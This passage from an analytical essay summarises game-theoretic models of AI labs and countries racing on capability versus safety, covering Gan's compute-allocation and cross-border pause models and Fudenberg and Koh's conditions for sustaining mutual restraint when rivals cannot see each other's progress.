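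Extra safety work gives labs a reason to speed up, which offsets part of its benefit. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026 will slow the race, since the companies agreed to safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed.

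The calculation partly supports Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional commitment. If one lab alone slows to the common-rule level, the risk falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the full rule would achieve. But the other two labs also slow down, from 50% to 35%, instead of pulling further ahead. Restraint by one lab therefore still reduces risk in this setting, though the calculation leaves out Anthropic's concern about losing influence and the ability to do research.

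The labs in Gan's model never revise their choice, so they can't react to a particular release. The closest equivalent to a strong new Chinese model is the fourth lab in the table, which pushes the others to their maximum speed. A Chinese lab short of chips would be a weaker competitor than this fourth lab. Gan leaves foreign labs out of this paper.

The paper also finds that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Chinese open-weight releases don't create this situation, because Chinese labs release the weights after a delay and keep some research private, and the leading American labs publish much less.

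### When labs can't see each other's progress

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, unlike the labs in Gan's. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. A racing lab can't cut its own safety work in either model. The danger in both comes from capability getting ahead of safety.

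Their main result depends on how high the hazard is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain mutual restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain restraint even if each keeps its latest work secret for a long time. Between those values, restraint lasts only if each firm finds out soon enough when the other speeds up.

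An example of the middle case has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Mutual restraint is worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing ahead is worth 0.364 if the rival notices at once and 0.444 if it never notices. The two options are worth the same if the rival notices after 0.27 units of time, and racing ahead is worth more if the rival takes longer.

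A firm that cheats by working at top speed while its rival works at a fraction g of that speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out, where L is the lag between building a capability and deploying it. Fable 5 seems to have waited at least 75 days for release. With a lag that long and g = 0.5, the cheating firm would gain a lead of at least 37.5 days of full-speed work.

This creates a trade-off for safety, because longer testing before release also leaves rivals uninformed for longer. Labs could avoid it by revealing what their unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, access to a lab's internal work. They also assume that a model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample because it happened during an internal evaluation.

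### Rivals in different countries

Fudenberg and Koh treat their two firms identically and say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A cross-border version would need evaluators that both governments would trust inside their labs. Rendall and colleagues fear that national rivalry would instead lead to a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation.

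*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes between a leading country and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to borrow as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

In this setting, a monthly limit on risk in the leader's country alone lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the global probability if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable.

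A joint pause avoids this problem, but chips keep improving and accumulating while it lasts. The longer the pause, the faster a country that secretly broke it could catch up, so the other would have less time to respond and would need to monitor more closely. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, the agreement would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This gives some support to Amodei's proposal to combine a global slowdown with chip controls, as long as the controls don't make China refuse to take part.

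Gan also assumes that the follower learns half as much from a month of safety research as the leader does. At that rate, an extra year of safety work would reduce later danger to 60% of its previous level, compared with 36% for the leader. The one-half ratio describes a generic follower and was not measured in Chinese labs. Moonshot's data removal and Zhipu's security checks show that Chinese labs do some safety work, but not how much they learn from it. If they learned as quickly as American labs, it would be less dangerous for them to catch up than Gan's example implies, and the case against one country slowing down alone would be weaker.
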